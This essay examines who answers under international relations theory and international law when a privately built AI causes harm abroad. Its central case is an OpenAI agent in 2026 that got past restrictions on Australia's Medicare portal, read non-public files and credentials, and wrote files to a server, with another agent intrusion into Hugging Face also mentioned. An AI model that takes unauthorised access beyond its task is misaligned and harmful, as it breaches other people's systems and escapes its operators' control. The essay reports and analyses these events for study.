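# Who bears great-power responsibilities when frontier AI is built by private firms

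## What special responsibilities are and why private AI companies complicate them

In the study of international relations, a special responsibility is a duty that only some members of international society have, because of their capability and role and because others accept the allocation. Theorists use "international society" to mean the world's states to the extent that they treat one another as bound by common rules. Special responsibilities usually fall to the great powers, which are among the most capable states and which others recognise as having special rights and duties in managing international order. The five permanent members of the United Nations Security Council hold their seats and vetoes on roughly this basis.

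The theorists who developed these ideas assumed that the strongest states would also hold the decisive capabilities of the day. Artificial intelligence does not fit this assumption well, because private firms, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, develop the most capable general-purpose AI systems. Such firms are called frontier AI companies. A company's home state is the one where it is incorporated or does its main work, and whose law mainly governs it. For all three firms, that is the United States. Governments and scholars disagree about who should be held responsible when a frontier AI company's system does harm abroad. In the second half of 2026, Australia's government had to deal with a small and unusually well-documented case of this kind.

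### The breach of Australia's Medicare portal

Services Australia, the agency that runs Australia's universal health insurance scheme, Medicare, published figures on the scheme through a public website, the Medicare Statistics Reporting Service. In June 2026 OpenAI was training and evaluating an experimental model, meant only for internal use, without the full safeguards of its public products. The model worked as an agent, using software tools to carry out a task over many steps. According to the company's statement, much of which appears in IT-Online's *OpenAI promises to do better after Australian breaches* (2026), OpenAI sets its models research questions so that they learn to find and interpret published information. One question concerned government spending per person on medicines for skin conditions in Victoria.

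The agent first tried and failed to reach non-public data at another federal body, the Australian Institute of Health and Welfare. It then got past the restrictions on the Medicare portal, read public and non-public files, and wrote its own files to a server. This happened on 18 June, or between 4 and 5 a.m. on 19 June in eastern Australia. OpenAI maintains that it did not intend any of this. Nobody at OpenAI or Services Australia noticed at the time.

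OpenAI discovered the Australian intrusion almost two months later, only because it was investigating another one. In July its agents had broken into Hugging Face, an American company that runs a platform for AI models, and OpenAI began checking old training and evaluation runs for other victims. TechRadar's *'This situation is obviously unacceptable'* dates the Australian discovery to 11 August. OpenAI's security team didn't notify Services Australia until 10 September, 84 days after the intrusion, when it emailed an address the agency keeps for tip-offs from the public. *OpenAI apologizes for agents breaching Australian government websites without authorization* (Smalley and Greig, 2026) reports OpenAI's explanation that it wanted to investigate first and give the government a full account.

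Australia caused some of the later delay. The email arrived at 2.42 in the morning and went unread until the agency's cybersecurity staff did their daily inbox check on the afternoon of 11 September. On 15 September they confirmed the weakness, graded the incident "low" in impact, told the Australian Signals Directorate (the government's electronic intelligence and cyber agency) and took the portal offline. The Prime Minister's office and the country's AI Safety Institute heard about it on 19 September. This timeline comes from Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach*, which draws on almost 100 pages of emails and text messages that the responsible minister, Katy Gallagher, released to parliament on 23 November. In one message, the agency's security chief writes that he will ask OpenAI to agree to publish nothing about the breach unless both sides consent.

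Australia's Prime Minister, Anthony Albanese, made the matter public on 23 September in New York, where he was attending the UN General Assembly. He had told OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, by telephone of Australia's "extreme concern", according to Cyprus Mail's *OpenAI agent hacks Australian government health portal* (2026). Altman admitted in the call that the company had not done enough, according to FBC News' *Government’s AI hack reveal all in the timing*. Albanese also promised legal consequences, but Hall pointed out in *OpenAI’s agent hacking Australia is a warning for governments everywhere* that no case about this kind of autonomous hacking had yet gone to court, so it was unclear what those consequences could be.

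In its public apology, *How we will do better for Australia* (28 September 2026), OpenAI conceded that its models had accessed government websites without authorisation and that it should have handled its response better. It named three other bodies whose systems its models had interacted with: the Australian Institute of Health and Welfare, the crime statistics bureau of New South Wales and the Victorian Department of Health. These cases were milder. The material from the Institute, for example, appears to have been public already. OpenAI did not find that a model had accessed an individual's medical or criminal records in any of the four cases.

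One detail changed between the company's two accounts. In the email of 10 September, the security team reported no evidence that the model had accessed credentials, the passwords and keys that open a system. The later statement, as IT-Online relays it, lists credentials among the things the model retrieved. Between the two, on 18 September, a government official sent up a briefing for the minister that repeated the earlier assurance almost word for word. A continuing investigation can honestly reach a new result, and Services Australia was checking its own logs at the time. But the first official account of an intrusion into a government system very closely followed the provisional findings of the company whose model had intruded.

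Australia called on Altman to attend a parliamentary inquiry. OpenAI offered its chief strategy officer, Jason Kwon, instead (NDTV Profit, *OpenAI Pledges Task Force After Hacking Of Australia Government Website*). Kwon appeared before the Joint Select Committee on Artificial Intelligence in Sydney on 6 October and began with an apology. He promised that OpenAI would tell affected parties immediately in future, and said it was reviewing its agents' tests as far back as November 2025 (Pearlman 2026, *OpenAI contrite at Australian inquiry on breaches but avoids full public glare*). He also accepted that the breach might never have come to light if OpenAI had not sent its email (Information Age, *OpenAI grilled over rogue agents by Australian inquiry*). By then OpenAI had notified more than 100 organisations worldwide of incidents in which its agents had taken unintended actions.

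The government formally responded on 10 November. Ministers accepted all 18 recommendations from a rapid review by the government's own agencies, but kept the review unpublished. Albanese announced an AI safety regulator with power to impose significant penalties, and a legal duty on companies to report cyber incidents and misaligned behaviour (conduct by an AI system that its operators did not intend). He plans to bring the legislation to parliament in 2027. The review's wording is more tentative than the announcement. According to Bot Mutiny's blog post *Australia AI Incident Reporting After OpenAI Medicare Breach* (2026), recommendation 3 was for the government to "consider" mandatory reporting.

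Another recommendation is to create a "failure to prevent" offence. It would apply when a model engages in harmful conduct and the company that developed it fails to take reasonable steps to stop the harm. The reason for it is that Australia's Criminal Code punishes unauthorised access to restricted data when a person intends the access and knows it is unauthorised, and in the Medicare case it is hard to say who that person would be. No court has considered the question, and none seems likely to on these facts. The Australian Federal Police said in early November that it had received no formal report of a crime, had not begun an investigation and saw no need for further action at that stage, according to Information Age's *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach*.

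It is not publicly known whether Australia also raised the matter with the US government. Pearlman's report of the hearing, Smalley and Greig's of the apology and Information Age's of the November measures all describe dealings with the company, and none mentions an approach to Washington or a comment from an American official on the breach. Allies often raise such matters in private, so the lack of reports is only weak evidence that Australia did not. US leaders' public statements were about other matters. President Trump used a speech at the UN to attack calls to restrain AI, FBC News reported, while Australia had joined 21 other countries in calling for global oversight of the technology. Washington had also earlier criticised Australia's rules for technology companies, such as its ban on social media for children under 16.

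The Australian government had reason to settle things with OpenAI directly. It wants frontier companies to train models in Australia because it expects their presence to give the authorities more access and influence. Michael Horowitz, a political scientist at the University of Pennsylvania, told Hall that the two sides should be able to work it out because Australia wanted OpenAI there. A country with less to offer the company, or on worse terms with the United States, might have struggled more to get even an apology.

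### Great powers and their duties

Most discussions of great-power responsibility start from Hedley Bull's *The Anarchical Society* (1977). Bull held that calling a state a great power implies three things. First, at least two powers have comparable status, so they form a club with a rule of membership. Second, the members are in the front rank of military strength. Third, other states, as well as the members' own leaders and peoples, recognise them as having certain special rights and duties.

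Bull's definition of a great power requires recognition as well as military strength. Napoleonic France and Nazi Germany had armies of the first rank, but on Bull's account they were not great powers in the proper sense, because neither their own leaders nor others regarded them as having special rights and responsibilities. A strong state is a great power only while it and others accept that the role carries obligations.

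For Bull, great powers are entitled to a say in questions that affect the peace and security of the whole system, and they should be willing to adjust their own policies in light of their managerial responsibilities. They are responsible for preserving the general balance of power, avoiding or controlling crises among themselves, and trying to limit the wars that do break out. They also use their influence over smaller states, sometimes jointly, in ways that can keep order without being fair.

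Bull observed that great powers cannot spell out their special position in full, because other states would resent it too much in a society that officially rests on equality. In a later essay, "The Great Irresponsibles?" (1980), he argued that the United States and the Soviet Union were doing little to earn the standing they claimed. A critic can go further and treat all talk of responsibility as a cover for privilege. But weaker states can also use such talk, because a government that has claimed a managerial role has a harder time replying that a problem is none of its business.

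Mlada Bukovansky, Ian Clark, Robyn Eckersley and colleagues developed the idea at book length in *Special Responsibilities* (2012). They start from the tension between states' sovereign equality, which Article 2 of the UN Charter makes a founding principle of the organisation, and their vastly unequal material power. If every state had identical duties, problems that need great resources would go unsolved. If everything were left to power, strong states would do what suited them and weak states would have no standing to complain. Special responsibilities are a middle ground in which some states carry heavier duties because of what they can do, and the others accept the difference and gain grounds for holding them to those duties.

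The UN Charter pairs responsibility with privilege. Article 24 gives the Security Council primary responsibility for maintaining international peace and security, and Article 27 gives each permanent member a veto over the Council's substantive decisions.

The book's cases are nuclear proliferation, climate change and global finance, and the climate case shows how an allocation of responsibility can fail. Under the 1992 UN climate convention, countries have "common but differentiated responsibilities", and developed countries should take the lead. The wording left open whether rich countries should go first because they had emitted the most or because they could best afford to act. American governments never accepted past emissions as a basis for obligation, and in 2001 President George W. Bush rejected the Kyoto Protocol, which bound developed countries to cut emissions and exempted large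 developing ones. A state can therefore be fully capable of a task and still refuse the role. Bukovansky and her colleagues conclude that power is partly social, so the United States can have great influence on one issue and much less on another, depending on whether others see its position as legitimate.

On this account, a special responsibility requires capability, a role and acceptance by others. The book looks mainly at states, though it touches on other actors, and a state would naturally be expected to meet all three conditions. With frontier AI, the conditions may be split between a company and its home state. The company can have the capability without a public role, while the state has the role and is generally recognized as a great power, but its officials have never seen the model that caused the harm.

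### Four ways of being responsible

The word "responsible" has different meanings, and arguments about AI companies quickly go wrong when people confuse them. The legal philosopher H. L. A. Hart illustrated the difference in *Punishment and Responsibility* (1968) with a story about a sea captain. As captain, the man was responsible for the safety of his passengers and crew. He got drunk and lost the ship, so he was responsible for the loss. The first sense is forward-looking and refers to a job somebody has to do, while the second is backward-looking and refers to an event somebody has to account for.

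A party that has done nothing wrong can still have a forward-looking duty, because it is well placed to help or because it holds an office. A party is normally answerable for the past only if it has some connection with what happened: it caused it, ordered it, profited from it or should have stopped it. Most of the literature on great powers concerns forward-looking duties. After a breach, a government's first demands tend to be about the past. Albanese wanted to know what had happened and why it had taken so long to tell him. Within days, the question of who should prevent future breaches also came up, and Australia turned out to share that responsibility. Albanese said the investigation would also examine why government systems had missed the intrusion, and OpenAI's Kwon suggested to the committee that Australian organisations should spend more on protecting their websites.

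Moral and legal responsibility also differ. A legal duty needs a rule in force that applies to the party and, in practice, a body with the power to apply it, while a moral duty needs only a good reason that others can put to the party. OpenAI has accepted moral responsibility for its handling of the breach in plain terms. Its legal responsibility for past conduct is undetermined, since nobody has brought a charge or a claim. Both OpenAI and Anthropic acknowledged to the Australian parliament that breach notification was at their own discretion, according to The Standard's *Australia to mandate AI breach reporting, create regulator after OpenAI breach*. Both said they would welcome a law requiring it. Until Australia passes one, a foreign government that wants prompt notice must rely on the company's conscience or concern for its reputation.

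General duties also differ from special ones. Everyone, from a teenager to a large laboratory, has a general duty to stay out of other people's computer systems. If an organisation has a duty to build a working incident-reporting system for agents that no other organisation can run, that duty is special, because only a few parties could discharge it. The Medicare breach violated the general duty. States have not settled whether anyone had a special duty as well, so it is unclear whether anyone failed in one.

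### The contrast with nuclear weapons

Nuclear weapons, which Bull and his contemporaries constantly had in mind, are the clearest example of the older pattern. In the United States, the Atomic Energy Act of 1946 put fissionable material and weapons production in government hands. Private firms did much of the work. DuPont built and ran the wartime plutonium reactors at Hanford, in Washington State, for its costs plus a fee of one dollar. But DuPont did not own the plutonium, could not sell it, and had no say over whether a bomb would be used, which was the President's decision.

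The same government signed the treaties. Under the Non-Proliferation Treaty of 1968, states that had exploded a nuclear device before 1967 may keep their weapons for the time being, but they must not transfer them, and Article VI requires them to negotiate in good faith towards disarmament. Critics complain, with reason, that the nuclear powers have done poorly on Article VI, and they know which governments are responsible.

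It was equally clear who was responsible when something went wrong. On 17 January 1966 an American B-52 bomber collided with its refuelling plane over the Spanish village of Palomares and lost four hydrogen bombs. None produced a nuclear explosion, but the conventional explosives in two went off on impact and scattered plutonium over farmland. US forces searched for the bombs, dug up contaminated soil and shipped it to South Carolina, and the US government paid compensation to villagers. The American ambassador swam off the coast to show that the water was safe. Boeing had built the aircraft, but the government owned the bombs, ordered the mission and paid for the clean-up. That clean-up was far from complete, and decades later Spain was still asking the United States to remove more soil.

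Palomares and the Medicare portal case were both accidents in which an American technology did something on an ally's territory that no American had intended, though the harms are not comparable. The cases differ in who had the capability to build and run the technology, who had the authority to permit or forbid it, and who was answerable for the result. At Palomares, the US government had all three roles. In the Medicare case, OpenAI had the capability, along with the records of what the model had done. American lawmakers had the authority to regulate how a company trains models in California. Australia had authority over its own portal and its own criminal law, but no practical means of compelling an executive who stayed in San Francisco to testify. OpenAI was answerable for the result, largely on terms it chose, including when to speak and whom to send.

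Altman's position that week shows how unsettled the roles have become. On the day Albanese revealed the breach, Altman had already addressed the Security Council, where the great powers hold vetoes, about the dangers of AI. A prime minister had also complained to him personally, much as he might have complained to another head of government. Neither event amounts to recognition in Bull's sense, because Altman was a guest without a vote, and no group of states has assigned OpenAI any duties in managing international order or agreed on what it would receive in return.

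The Medicare breach does little to prove that companies now hold the kind of capabilities that make a state a great power, but it is better evidence about answerability. The harm was small. Albanese himself called the breach's direct implications minor, and Kwon described the intrusion as not very sophisticated. One could fairly object that this was a familiar kind of private wrong, since oil companies and chemical manufacturers have long harmed people in foreign countries without anyone thinking that the theory of great powers needed repair. But a country that suffers an oil spill can see it and investigate on its own beaches, whereas the injured government here learned of the intrusion from the company responsible, at a time of the company's choosing.

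Another objection is that the split between capability and authority is a choice. A state that can pass laws governing a company is not a bystander, and the United States could require its AI companies to notify foreign governments within days. That seems correct, and it means the technology doesn't make the split inevitable. But until the United States acts, Australia still has no clear place to send its complaint. Rajesh Veeraraghavan of Georgetown University told Hall that responsibility for such incidents should rest solely with the AI companies. Many international lawyers would hold the home state responsible too.

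### The rival answers

International law can hold a company's home state responsible in two ways: through attribution, the rule by which a company's act can count as the act of a state, and through due diligence, a state's duty to take reasonable measures to stop activities under its jurisdiction from seriously harming other states. Some people also hold the home state responsible on political grounds, whatever the law provides, because it can control the company and gains from its strength. Others hold that the companies themselves have taken on quasi-state duties, meaning duties normally held by governments, because of their power or the functions they perform. Their opponents reply that a company has no public mandate and, like any other firm, need only obey the law, take care and pay for the damage it does. Advocates of public control want to put the most powerful systems under government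 direction, so that whoever controls them also answers for them. Some observers doubt that anybody can properly be made to answer at present, which is known as a responsibility gap, and look for a party to carry backstop responsibility, the duty to act or pay when whoever had the first duty fails to.

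## When international law makes a state answer for a private company

Under international law, a state is responsible for its own wrongful acts, which do not normally include the conduct of private companies. A government that wants to hold the United States responsible for something OpenAI did must therefore argue either that the company's conduct is legally attributable to the United States or that American officials failed to exercise due diligence. The two arguments need different evidence, and attribution is much the weaker argument for AI companies.

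### Attribution

The rules for attributing conduct to a state are set out in articles completed in 2001 by the International Law Commission, a body of legal experts elected by the UN General Assembly. The articles are not a treaty, but courts and governments mostly treat them as a statement of customary law, the unwritten rules that states follow and accept as binding. International law does not make a state answer for people or companies merely because they are linked to it by nationality or incorporation. The Commission explained that this is partly to limit responsibility to conduct that involves the state as an organisation, and partly to respect the autonomy of people who act on their own account.

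Article 4 covers the organs of the state, including ministries, courts, soldiers, police, and provincial and city authorities. An American intelligence agency that sent an AI agent into a foreign network would clearly fall under it. So would a California state agency, since a federal government can't avoid responsibility by blaming one of its component states. A government also can't avoid responsibility by refusing to call a body an "organ" when it functions as one. OpenAI is not an organ under American law and does not function as one.

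Article 5 covers people and companies outside the government that national law empowers to exercise governmental authority, such as private security firms that guard prisoners or airlines with delegated immigration powers. The state answers only for their use of that authority. If a railway company has its own police, the state answers for an arrest on the platform but not for ticket sales. The law must specifically confer the power, and permitting or regulating an activity isn't enough. Article 5 therefore doesn't cover training a language model, a commercial activity that American law permits. It would apply if a government gave an AI company statutory power to decide asylum claims, and Article 7 would then make the state answer even for decisions that broke its instructions. Arbitrators developed the Article 7 rule in cases about soldiers and officials, including two Mexican officers who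 shot a Frenchman after failing to extort money from him, but it would also suit an AI agent that departed from its instructions.

Article 8 covers private persons who in fact act on a state's instructions, or under its direction or control. It is the most promising article for anyone who sees the AI companies as instruments of the US government, which buys their products and has an interest in their success. The leading decision on how much control is enough is the International Court of Justice's *Case Concerning Military and Paramilitary Activities in and against Nicaragua* (1986). The United States had financed, trained and armed the contras, a rebel force fighting Nicaragua's government. The judges held the United States responsible for its own support of the contras, but not for the atrocities they committed. The contras' heavy dependence on American money and general US control over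 the force were not enough to make the United States responsible for their acts. Nicaragua had to prove that the United States had "effective control" of the operations in which the violations occurred.

The Court applied the same test in its 2007 judgment in Bosnia's case against Serbia. It found that Bosnian Serb forces had committed genocide at Srebrenica in July 1995, when they killed more than 7,000 Muslim men and boys. Serbia had paid and supplied those forces, but the Court was not satisfied that Serbia had directed or effectively controlled the massacre. Bosnia had relied on a looser test of "overall control", which the war crimes tribunal for the former Yugoslavia had used in its 1999 *Tadić* judgment. The Court declined to use that test for state responsibility because, in its view, the test would make states responsible for conduct too weakly connected to them.

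By this standard, Australia would need to show that American officials directed the training run in which OpenAI's agent entered the Medicare portal, and that the intrusion was part of what they directed. There is no public evidence of that. Neither government contracts nor a government shareholding would be enough. The tribunal that heard American claims against Iran declined to attribute a state-owned oil company's seizure of property to the Iranian state, because there was no proof that the government had used its ownership to bring about the seizure.

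Military contracts could produce a harder case, in which a defence ministry instructs a company to run a lawful operation and the company's AI agent does something unlawful. A state is not generally responsible when outsiders carry out its lawful instructions unlawfully. But if the state has effective control of the operation, it is responsible even when a person or an AI agent ignores a particular instruction. So the more closely officials supervise a company's agents, the more of the agents' misbehaviour may be attributed to the state.

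Under Article 11, a state can become responsible for a private act by adopting it afterwards. When militants seized the American embassy in Tehran in November 1979, the seizure was not at first an act of Iran. The Court held that it became one when Ayatollah Khomeini and other Iranian authorities approved it and decided to keep the hostages. Approval alone is not enough, because governments often endorse conduct without intending to take responsibility for it. The state has to identify the conduct and clearly adopt it as its own. The United States has not done so for any of OpenAI's intrusions, and competent government lawyers would probably advise against it.

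Just Security's *Governing AI Agents Globally* also concludes that the actions of AI agents in general are not directly attributable to a state. It was written by staff of the Partnership on AI, a non-profit that brings together AI companies and civil-society organisations. The conclusion seems right for agents in commercial use, though not for one that a government runs itself.

### How courts built the duty of due diligence

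A state may have a duty to prevent a harm even if it did not cause it. In 1923 gunmen in Greece murdered Enrico Tellini, an Italian general who was helping to mark out the Albanian border. A commission of jurists advised the League of Nations that a state was responsible for such a crime only if it had neglected reasonable measures to prevent it and to bring the criminals to justice. The murder remained a private act, and Greece could be responsible only for failing to take such measures.

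The best-known early case concerned a private shipyard. In 1862, while Britain was neutral in the American Civil War, Laird's yard at Birkenhead, near Liverpool, was finishing a fast steamer for agents of the southern Confederacy. The American minister in London, Charles Francis Adams, spent weeks sending the Foreign Office evidence of the ship's purpose. The government's lawyers advised detaining it, but on 29 July, before anyone acted on the advice, the ship left on what its owners called a trial trip. It took on guns in the Azores, became the *Alabama*, and captured or burned some 65 merchant vessels before the US Navy sank it in 1864.

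In 1872, five arbitrators in Geneva decided that Britain had failed to use due diligence and awarded the United States $15.5 million in gold. They held Britain liable for the *Alabama* and the *Florida*, both built in British yards, and for what a third raider, the *Shenandoah*, did after it recruited men in Melbourne. They held that the diligence a neutral owed depended on the risk that its failure would create for the countries at war. They also rejected Britain's plea that its own statutes gave officials too little power to stop the ships. The award has limited value as a precedent because Britain had agreed in the Treaty of Washington of 1871 that the arbitrators should apply a due-diligence rule, while denying that the rule had been law in 1862. But the principle that a state can't excuse itself by pointing to its own weak statutes has lasted, and it matters for AI, where the usual excuse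 for inaction is that no law yet covers the subject.

The *Trail Smelter* arbitration extended the principle from war to industry. A privately owned plant at Trail, in British Columbia, smelted lead and zinc a few miles north of the border, and its sulphur dioxide damaged crops and timber in Washington State. Canada paid $350,000 for damage up to the start of 1932 and agreed to arbitrate the rest. The tribunal awarded a further $78,000 in 1938. In 1941 it held that no state may let its territory be used in a way that causes injury by fumes in another state's territory, "when the case is of serious consequence" and there is clear and convincing evidence of the injury. It also ordered limits on the plant's emissions. It did not compensate the US government for the cost of investigating the fumes. Canada had accepted many of the legal points before the arbitration, as Britain had in the *Alabama*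 case.

In October 1946 two British destroyers struck mines in Albanian waters in the Corfu Channel, and 44 sailors died. The International Court of Justice never established who had laid the mines. In 1949 it found that they could not have been laid without Albania's knowledge, because Albania watched the channel closely, and that Albania should have warned approaching ships. It held that every state has an obligation not to knowingly allow its territory to be used for acts contrary to the rights of other states. The Court ordered Albania to pay £843,947 in damages, which Albania did not settle until the 1990s.

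The judges in *Corfu Channel* also dealt with a problem of evidence that recurs with AI. They refused to assume that a state knows everything that happens on its territory, but because that state controls access to the proof, they allowed the injured state to rely more freely on inference and circumstantial evidence. They still held that the Royal Navy had violated Albanian sovereignty by sweeping the channel without Albania's consent, three weeks after the explosions, to collect the mines as evidence. A court today would probably be no more sympathetic to a government that broke into an AI company's servers to read the logs.

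*Pulp Mills*, which the Court decided in 2010, shows what due diligence requires from a regulator day to day. Uruguay had authorised a Finnish company to build a large mill on the river it shares with Argentina. Argentina said that the mill would pollute the water and that Uruguay had gone ahead without the notice and consultation that a 1975 treaty required. The Court declared that Uruguay had broken its procedural obligations, but it found no proof of harmful pollution. It awarded Argentina no money and did not order the mill to close. The Court said that due diligence requires a state to adopt suitable rules, enforce them and monitor operators, including private ones. If an industrial project may do significant harm across a border, the state must also ensure that someone assesses the environmental impact first.

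The Court's unanimous advisory opinion on climate change, given on 23 July 2025, goes furthest on private companies. The General Assembly had asked what states must do about greenhouse gases and what follows if they fail. Much of the pollution comes from private firms, and some governments argued that they could not answer for it. The Court replied that a state may be responsible even if the firms' emissions are not attributed to it. The state answers for its own failure to take the regulatory and legislative measures needed to limit emissions by private actors under its jurisdiction. The opinion isn't binding. It also concerns environmental harm, so applying it to AI requires an analogy.

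Courts applying these rulings require that the state knew or should have known of a sufficiently serious danger, had the capacity to act on it, and failed to take measures that were reasonable in the circumstances. A state's capacity varies with its resources and its influence over whoever creates the danger, and graver risks demand greater care. Due diligence is a duty to make a proper effort, so a state that has made one is not liable merely because harm happened anyway.

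### What Australia would have to prove

Australia would first need to show that the Medicare breach infringed one of its rights. Governments disagree about whether such an intrusion from abroad violates sovereignty, even when another government carries it out. Britain has maintained since 2018 that sovereignty is not a separate rule against such operations, while France holds that unauthorised entry into its systems may violate its sovereignty. Most governments that can spy on foreign networks do so, and they have little wish to make the rule strict.

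Knowledge would be the hardest element to prove. OpenAI did not notice the intrusion of 18 June until August, so American officials can hardly have known of it when it happened. Australia would have to argue that they should have foreseen the general danger that agents in training with internet access would break into other people's computers. The Srebrenica judgment leaves some room for this argument. Although the Court did not attribute the massacre to Serbia, it held Serbia in breach of its duty to prevent genocide, which arises as soon as a state learns, or should normally have learned, of a serious risk. But Serbia's leaders had specific reasons to fear a massacre, whereas the events that made the danger from AI agents plain, starting with the attack on Hugging Face in July, came after the Medicare breach. Just Security also notes that responsibility usually arises for foreseeable harm,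 and an agent's actions may not be foreseeable.

The next claimant will therefore have a stronger case. By October 2026 OpenAI had notified more than 100 organisations of unintended actions by its agents, so the US government could not plausibly claim to be surprised by a similar breach in 2027.

The weeks between OpenAI's discovery on 11 August and its email on 10 September are closer to *Corfu Channel*. If a US agency learned of the intrusion in that time and kept silent, Australia could argue that the United States had a duty to warn, as Albania had in that case. That would be Australia's best argument, but no public record shows that any agency knew.

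Capacity is much easier to prove. The federal government can regulate companies in California, and after the *Alabama* award it could not excuse itself by pointing to the gaps that exist in its statutes. The main federal hacking law, the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, punishes intentional access without authorisation, so it raises the same problem of intent as Australia's Criminal Code. California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, in force since January 2026, requires developers to report critical safety incidents to a state office, but it counts a loss of control over a model only if death or bodily injury results.

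Australia would also have to name the measure that the United States should have taken. It might say that the US government should have required companies to isolate experimental agents from the open internet, review their logs promptly, or notify victims within days. OpenAI found the intrusion by going back through old runs, so an earlier review was evidently possible. *From Compute to Coercion*, a paper on covert operations that use AI, suggests that governments could also require companies that rent out computing power to identify customers, preserve records, report defined kinds of high-risk activity and suspend access in some cases. How much a government should demand would depend on how severe and likely the harm is, what the provider knows, and how much control it has. The paper considers how states could meet their own duty of due diligence by regulating providers, and does not claim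 that providers owe that duty under international law.

The United States would probably reply that Australia had no law of this kind in June 2026 either, and does not plan to bring one to parliament until 2027. That makes it hard for Australia to argue that every reasonable state would have taken this measure. Its claim is also weak on the seriousness of the harm, because its own officials graded the incident low in impact. Most of the cost seems to have come from investigating and replacing a portal, and the *Trail Smelter* tribunal refused compensation for investigation.

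However strong its claim, Australia could not bring a case against the United States without Washington's consent. The United States withdrew its general acceptance of the International Court of Justice's jurisdiction in 1985, while Nicaragua's case against it was pending, and the *Alabama* and *Trail Smelter* tribunals heard those disputes only because both governments agreed to arbitrate. Even with consent, Australia would very probably lose on the public facts.

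### Whether due diligence binds in cyberspace

Governments also disagree about whether the rule applies to computer networks. In 2015 a UN group of government experts, including Americans, Russians and Chinese, agreed on a voluntary norm that states "should not knowingly allow" others to use their territory for internationally wrongful acts using information technology. Some governments take the word "voluntary" as proof that no binding rule exists, while others reply that a voluntary norm can repeat an existing duty.

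The United States told the UN in 2021 that it had not identified the state practice and legal conviction needed to make due diligence a general obligation under international law. That position extends beyond cyberspace, and it is an odd one for the country that won both the *Alabama* and *Trail Smelter* cases. Britain took a narrower position the same year, saying that practice did not yet establish a specific rule for cyberspace. New Zealand has said that it is not yet convinced, and Israel has seen little beyond voluntary cooperation. France, Germany, the Netherlands, Finland and Japan treat due diligence as an obligation. The African Union's members endorsed it in a common position in 2024, and the European Union's members did so in a joint declaration later that year. Supporters outnumber doubters, but the doubters include the United States, where the leading AI companies are based.

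Australia's published position is cautious. Australia considers that a state "should" take reasonable steps to end an internationally wrongful act originating from its territory if it is aware of the act and able to end it. An internationally wrongful act is by definition the act of a state, so the position, taken literally, does not cover a private company's agent. Even if it did, it would apply only when the state was aware of the act. American lawyers would certainly cite this position against Australia.

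*'Cyber Due Diligence'* (2021), by Antonio Coco and Talita de Souza Dias, argues that states do not need a special rule for cyberspace. General duties to prevent harm apply to new technologies unless states have agreed otherwise, just as they applied to new kinds of factory without fresh state practice. This seems the better reading of *Corfu Channel*, where the Court relied on general principles and did not confine the obligation to the sea. But it leaves open how much the duty requires. The *Tallinn Manual 2.0* (2017), a study of international law and cyber operations, accepts that due diligence binds states in cyberspace, but limits the duty to operations with serious adverse consequences and rejects a general duty to take preventive measures in advance. On this view, a state would have to stop an attack it knew about, but would not have to supervise its technology companies to prevent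 one. Whether states have that supervisory duty is most of the question for AI.

### The claim that states must already regulate catastrophic AI risk

In *Confronting Catastrophic Risk* (2025), Druzin, Boute and Ramsden, legal scholars at the Chinese University of Hong Kong, argue for a much stronger duty without relying on cyber law. They are concerned that AI might escape human control and kill everyone. They accept that experts disagree about whether the danger is real, but say this disagreement does not excuse governments from acting.

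Druzin and colleagues start from the precautionary principle. States adopted a version of it at Rio de Janeiro in 1992, under which a lack of full scientific certainty is no reason to postpone cost-effective measures when there are threats of serious or irreversible damage. The principle began in environmental law, but they point to its use in treaties on chemicals and biotechnology, in trade rules on food safety and in European Union law on public health. They conclude that it has become a general principle that covers dangerous technology too. They also read it as requiring action, while more cautious lawyers think it only permits a state to regulate early.

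The other half of their argument rests on the right to life in the International Covenant on Civil and Political Rights. The covenant binds states, not private firms, as they acknowledge. But the Human Rights Committee, which monitors the covenant, holds that states must respond to reasonably foreseeable threats to life, and that a state can violate the right even if nobody dies. The European Court of Human Rights requires governments to license and supervise dangerous activities such as waste sites and reservoirs. The Inter-American Court of Human Rights has accepted that a state can be responsible for environmental damage abroad that originates on its territory. Together, these authorities would oblige a state to assess the risks of advanced AI, license and supervise its development, and prosecute those responsible if it kills people.

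John McGinnis, an American law professor, objects that the benefits of AI are certain and the existential danger speculative, so regulation should wait until governments know more. Druzin and colleagues respond by citing Cass Sunstein, a prominent critic of the precautionary principle, who makes an exception for catastrophes to which nobody can assign a probability. That exception counters a demand for strict cost-benefit analysis, but it does not settle which measures would be cost-effective. Without knowing that, a court would struggle to say what a government had failed to do.

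The legal basis for this conclusion is weaker than it needs to be. A World Trade Organization panel observed in 2006 that no international court had authoritatively recognised precaution as a principle of general or customary law. Later rulings have been more favourable to the principle, but mostly in environmental cases. Druzin and colleagues also want developers to have to prove that their systems are safe before selling them, but admit that the idea lacks enough international support. In *Pulp Mills*, the Court declined to reverse the burden of proof on precautionary grounds.

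The human-rights cases are also less helpful than they first appear. The European judges ruled on the waste site after a methane explosion had killed 39 people in Istanbul, and the reservoir case followed a flood in Vladivostok. Druzin and colleagues cite *Daniel Billy v. Australia* (2022), in which Torres Strait Islanders complained about rising seas, to show that the Human Rights Committee will consider a threat ten or fifteen years away. But the Committee found no violation of the right to life, partly because that much time left room for protective measures. It did uphold the islanders' complaints about their homes and culture. A government accused of neglecting a future AI catastrophe would rely heavily on the right-to-life finding.

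A further obstacle is that the United States has long maintained that the covenant protects only people who are both within its territory and subject to its jurisdiction. On that view, it owes Australians nothing under the covenant for what American companies do to them, though it might still owe something to Americans.

Druzin and colleagues make a respectable case for what the law could become. Their weaker claim, that precaution entitles a state to regulate AI before the science is settled, is fairly safe. The claim that states are already in breach if they don't regulate goes well beyond what courts have decided.

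### Claiming for a risk before anyone is hurt

If the feared harm is human extinction, a right to sue afterwards is worthless, so any claim has to be brought before the harm occurs. The general law does not help, because under Article 14 of the Commission's articles, a state breaches a duty to prevent an event only when the event occurs. In 2007 the International Court applied this rule strictly even to genocide, explaining that a state that could have acted and did not is not responsible if the genocide never takes place.

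Procedural duties are different because a state can break them before any damage happens. Argentina won on procedure in *Pulp Mills* without proving pollution. In 2015 the Court found that Costa Rica had broken international law by building a road along a river on the Nicaraguan border without first assessing the environmental impact, even though Nicaragua failed to prove significant harm. A state worried about AI could similarly argue that the home state never required a proper risk assessment before a company trained or released a dangerous system.

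Extending this duty to AI would be bold, because the Court has recognised it for projects that threaten the environment, and the Commission's separate 2001 articles on preventing transboundary harm cover only physical consequences. It would also be hard to apply. The government responsible for a mill on the River Uruguay knows to consult the one foreign neighbour downstream, but an AI agent can reach a server in any country. The home state would have to consult every country, or somebody would have to decide which ones are at enough risk to be consulted.

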